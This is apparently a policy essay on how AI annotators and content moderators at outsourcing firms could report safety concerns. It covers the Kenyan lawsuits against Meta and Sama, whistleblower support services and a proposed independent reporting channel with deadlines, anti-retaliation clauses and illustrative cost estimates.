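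The moderators have won most of the early rulings but have not yet had a trial. Mediation failed in 2023, and that December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. On 22 April 2026 it ordered a Meta director to face cross-examination over an affidavit, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute the affidavit's claim that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. Neither decision settles who is liable, and ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that both companies have defended their employment practices. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called in November for compensation and tighter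 regulation of outsourcing.

Kenyan legislators have considered a law that would make outsourcing firms liable for any claim about an employee's contract and bar them from arguing that someone else had benefited from the work, according to Tech in Africa. Critics said this would shield the foreign clients. Others feared that making clients liable would drive away foreign companies and the jobs they bring, according to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*. Tech workers challenged the bill in the High Court in September 2025, according to Nderi's *Kenya* (2025). Under such a law, workers might recover nothing from a firm in liquidation, such as Sama.

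Both employment cases are about labour grievances, but a third lawsuit, in Kenya's High Court, concerns a dangerous product. The plaintiffs are two Ethiopian researchers and a Kenyan human rights group, rather than suppliers' workers. They allege that Facebook fuelled violence in Ethiopia's civil war by amplifying hateful posts, and they ask the company to demote such posts and employ enough moderators who know the languages.

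Moderators can see this kind of danger in their work. One from Ethiopia's Tigray region told AlgorithmWatch that during the war there, an automated system required instant decisions on ambiguous posts, and that reviewers lost their bonuses as a result. The lost bonuses are a labour grievance and also evidence that the moderation process was unreliable during a war. That evidence would fall outside the scope of a channel that handled only pay.

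### Lawyers and technical advisers for insiders

Someone who suspects a danger can get independent advice before reporting it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets an insider ask a question anonymously through an encrypted tool. The insider and AIWI choose independent experts on the subject, and AIWI passes the question to them and their answers back. If the insider is still worried, AIWI helps them find a lawyer.

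The insider doesn't have to share confidential information, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. An annotator could ask, without naming the firm or copying a task, whether a five-minute limit is likely to let false medical answers into training data. The service is aimed at people inside AI companies, but because it is anonymous, a supplier's employee could probably use it too. The experts can say whether a worry is reasonable, but they can't demand a developer's records to find out whether it is true.

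Legal help is harder to get from outside the United States. AIWI's *LASST* describes a legal defence fund that pays whistleblowers' legal costs and offers free, confidential advice from lawyers. The fund accepts contractors and people with "any other 'insider' relationship", which should include suppliers' employees and evaluators' staff, but only for legal problems in the United States. The annotator in Nairobi would therefore need to have a US legal issue to apply. AIWI notes that the funds for AI insiders may also refuse any case.

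Whistleblower Aid, which provides lawyers and practical support, has represented people from Facebook and Twitter. About half its cases involve technology companies, according to AIWI, and it can bring in AIWI's technical experts. It specialises in high-stakes cases, so it might not take on a rater's concern about one project.

AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. The count leaves out people who took advice and then stayed silent, or whose employer fixed the problem.

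### What changes when the complaint is about a model

A shared channel shouldn't close a safety report just because the reporter is satisfied, or drop it because a freelancer has moved to another job. Someone else has to decide whether the danger remains. Unlike a garment worker who complains about a missing month's wages and knows whether the factory has paid, an annotator can't tell whether a developer has repaired a model, and the patients whom a false answer might harm don't know that anyone has complained.

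An investigator with access to the payroll can settle most wage claims, but checking a concern about an AI model may require medical knowledge, repeated tests and the developer's cooperation. The details of a report can also be dangerous if they leak, especially a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

The greatest difficulty is that the buyer may be at fault, for example if its price and deadline led to the annotator's time limit. Rival developers can't stop buying from the buyer, as brands can from a factory, because they aren't the buyer's customers.

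The labour model is still useful for protecting the person who reports. If an outsourcing firm stops giving an annotator work, its clients can press it to reverse the decision, much as brands press a factory. Workplace training and an investigator independent of both the firm and the client should also transfer. Assessing the AI model requires other methods, closer to those used for flaw reports and nuclear defects.

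### A shared channel, step by step

Several developers could sign a binding agreement and fund a nonprofit that takes safety reports from anyone who works on their models. Developers and suppliers together would hold fewer than half the seats on its board, and workers' organisations and independent experts would hold the rest. This should help the nonprofit avoid the loss of independence that occurred when factory owners joined the board in Bangladesh. Each developer would pay a yearly fee in advance, based on its spending on outside data work and testing, so that none could cut the nonprofit's funding in response to a report.

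Each developer puts a flow-down clause in its contracts with suppliers, who must repeat it in contracts with subcontractors and workers. Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, quotes similar advice from Keri Lloyd, a human rights consultant, who wants contracts for platform work to provide for independent investigators, several languages and a way for buyer and supplier to escalate complaints together. For safety concerns, the clause would contain these terms:

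- Workers may report to the receiver, the developer, a regulator or a lawyer despite any NDA.
- Every task screen shows the receiver's contact details and a project code.
- The task timer stops while a worker writes a report, and the supplier pays for that time.
- The supplier keeps the relevant task and performance records once the receiver asks for them.
- Neither the supplier nor the developer may penalise or blacklist anyone for a report made in good faith.

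When annotators don't know which developer ordered their work, the receiver can look it up from the project code. Annotators can't learn anything from the code that the developer wants to keep secret.

The annotator in Nairobi sees colleagues approving false medical answers because they have only five minutes to check each one. The annotator reports this in Swahili without giving a name, and includes the project code and three task numbers. The deadlines below for acknowledgement and feedback follow the EU Whistleblower Directive.

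| Step | Deadline | The annotator's report |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Day 7 | The receiver replies through an anonymous inbox and asks how common the problem is |
| Sorting | Day 14 | A complaint about unpaid overtime goes to a labour investigator; the rest goes to the technical panel |
| Technical check | Day 45 | The panel rechecks a sample of finished ratings |
| Developer's response | Day 60 | The developer accepts or disputes the finding and says what it will change |
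| Feedback | Day 90 | The receiver tells the annotator what the panel found and what the developer did |
| Escalation | After a missed deadline or an unresolved dispute | The receiver sends the case to a regulator and may start arbitration |
| Closure | After a second check | The panel confirms that the fault has gone or is no longer dangerous |

A report of imminent danger would skip the queue and reach the developer's safety staff within 24 hours.

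#### Sorting and checking

Many reports will be weak. A rater may report one odd answer that the developer already knows about, or object to an instruction that has a good explanation. The receiver could close some of these after asking the developer one question. It could also group reports, since complaints from 40 raters about the same time limit need only one investigation. It should be slow to reject a report for lack of proof, because the supplier and the developer hold most of the records.

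For the annotator's report, the panel might draw 200 ratings of medical answers at random and ask doctors to check those answers with no time limit. Suppose the doctors find that the raters approved 24 false answers, or 12% of the sample. With a sample of that size, the true rate for the project is probably between about 7% and 17%. To test whether the time limit caused the errors, the panel could give the same answers to other raters and allow 15 minutes per answer. If those raters approved only eight false answers, the time limit would be a likely cause.

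The developer might reply, as Google did about Bard, that ratings are only one of several things that shape a model. The panel would then ask how the developer used these ratings and whether the model gives false answers to the same kinds of question. The developer could discard the ratings, pay for new ones or delay a release. If it has already released the model, it may also need to warn deployers such as the clinics.

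#### Leaks and competitors

A panel that holds reports about several developers would attract spies and hackers, so it should hold as little as possible. Reporters would send task numbers, not footage or prompts, and the panel would look at sensitive material on the developer's own systems. This protects the material, but it lets the developer control what the panel sees. The panel would therefore need the right to choose its own samples, and the developer would have to log any changes to the records.

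A rival could also send in false reports. The target would lose some staff time but face no public accusation, because the receiver would publish only yearly totals and findings that the panel had upheld. Developers would not see reports about one another. If a fault probably affected several models, the receiver could describe it to each developer without saying where it came from. Finding panel members with no ties to any developer may be harder, since few people have the necessary expertise. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude anyone who had worked for the developer under review or a direct rival in the past two years.

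#### Keeping the reporter safe

Even a request for records could reveal who made an anonymous report. If only three people in Nairobi rated the medical answers in question, the outsourcing firm would suspect one of them. The receiver could hide the request among routine random checks of other projects and ask the annotator before passing on any identifying detail. These steps would take longer, cost more and not always protect the annotator's identity.

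If the firm correctly guesses who made the report and stops giving that annotator work, the clause has to provide a remedy. A contract could borrow two protections that Gitau and colleagues propose for US law: the 90-day presumption of retaliation, and temporary court orders once there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. The firm would have to justify its decision with records and keep paying the annotator until an arbitrator ruled. The annotator must be able to bring the case in Kenya, and to bring it against the developer as well in case the firm closes.

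#### When the developer refuses

If the developer disputes the finding or misses a deadline, the receiver could send the case to a regulator, such as the EU's AI Office. But the regulator might have no power to order a change if rushed ratings break no law, so the agreement needs its own means of enforcement. This could be binding arbitration, as under the Bangladesh Accord. The receiver or a workers' organisation could ask an arbitrator to make the developer redo the ratings or warn its customers. The receiver could also send the finding to the developer's outside auditor, if the developer has hired one under the White House accord.

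Developers would have least reason to sign this part. Brands joined the Accord after the Rana Plaza collapse, but AI developers have faced no comparable pressure over their suppliers. A government could make membership a condition of buying a developer's models. Without something like that, the first version would probably let the receiver publish a refusal but not compel a change, making it more like a National Contact Point than the Accord.

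#### If the developer drops the supplier

A developer could respond to the report by ending the outsourcing firm's contract. For a year after a report, a developer that wanted to end or sharply cut the contract should have to show an arbitrator that it had another reason. A complete ban would go too far, because developers need to be able to leave suppliers that do bad work, and a supplier that feared losing a client could arrange a safety report to protect itself.

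Even with a good reason, a developer would have to leave a supplier slowly. Runyon recommends notice and support for workers when a buyer and supplier end their contract. Three months' wages for the 1,108 people Sama laid off, at about $301 a month each, would have cost about $1 million. If developers had to set this money aside when they signed a contract, workers would get it even if the supplier went bankrupt. Colleagues would also have one less reason to be angry with the person who reported.

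### An illustrative workload for 10,000 workers

No one has run such a channel, so the workload figures below are only illustrative. They are based on the Fair Food Program's reporting rate and share of confirmed complaints, and on the assumption that safety concerns make up the same share of reports as at the Bangladesh Accord.

| | Basis | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from 10,000 workers | 284 complaints from about 20,000 farmworkers | 142 |
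| Safety concerns among them | 47% of the Accord's complaints were within its rules | 67 |
| Safety concerns confirmed | 32% of Fair Food Program complaints | 21 |
| Time spent sorting | Assumed 2 hours per report | 284 hours |
| Time spent on technical checks | Assumed 40 hours per safety concern | 2,680 hours |

This is work for fewer than two full-time people. If sorting costs $50 an hour and expert checking $150, the total is about $416,000 a year, or $42 per worker. That is a little over 1% of what 10,000 people would earn at Sama's average pay. The total leaves out translation, secure software, training sessions and arbitration, which could easily double it. If each doctor spent ten minutes on an answer, the annotator's case would take about 80 hours of doctors' and raters' time, but the panel could settle many other cases in an afternoon.

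The estimated reporting rate could be much too high or too low. Farmworkers mostly complain about things that happen to them, while an annotator gains nothing personally from reporting a false answer. At Fair Wear's rate of one complaint for every 12,700 workers, the receiver would hear from fewer than one person a year, and the developers would be paying for an idle panel. But raters see faulty answers all day, so they might report more often than estimated. Ten times the estimated number of reports would cost more than $4 million if each safety concern had its own full check, so the receiver would have to group duplicates and choose which to investigate first.

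A sensible trial would begin with a few suppliers and one subject, such as medical answers. Before more developers commit money, the receiver could measure how many reports arrive and how long the checks take. It should also give the panel some finished ratings from projects that nobody has complained about. If those contain as many false answers as the projects that workers reported, a low number of reports would mean workers were staying silent, not that the data was good.
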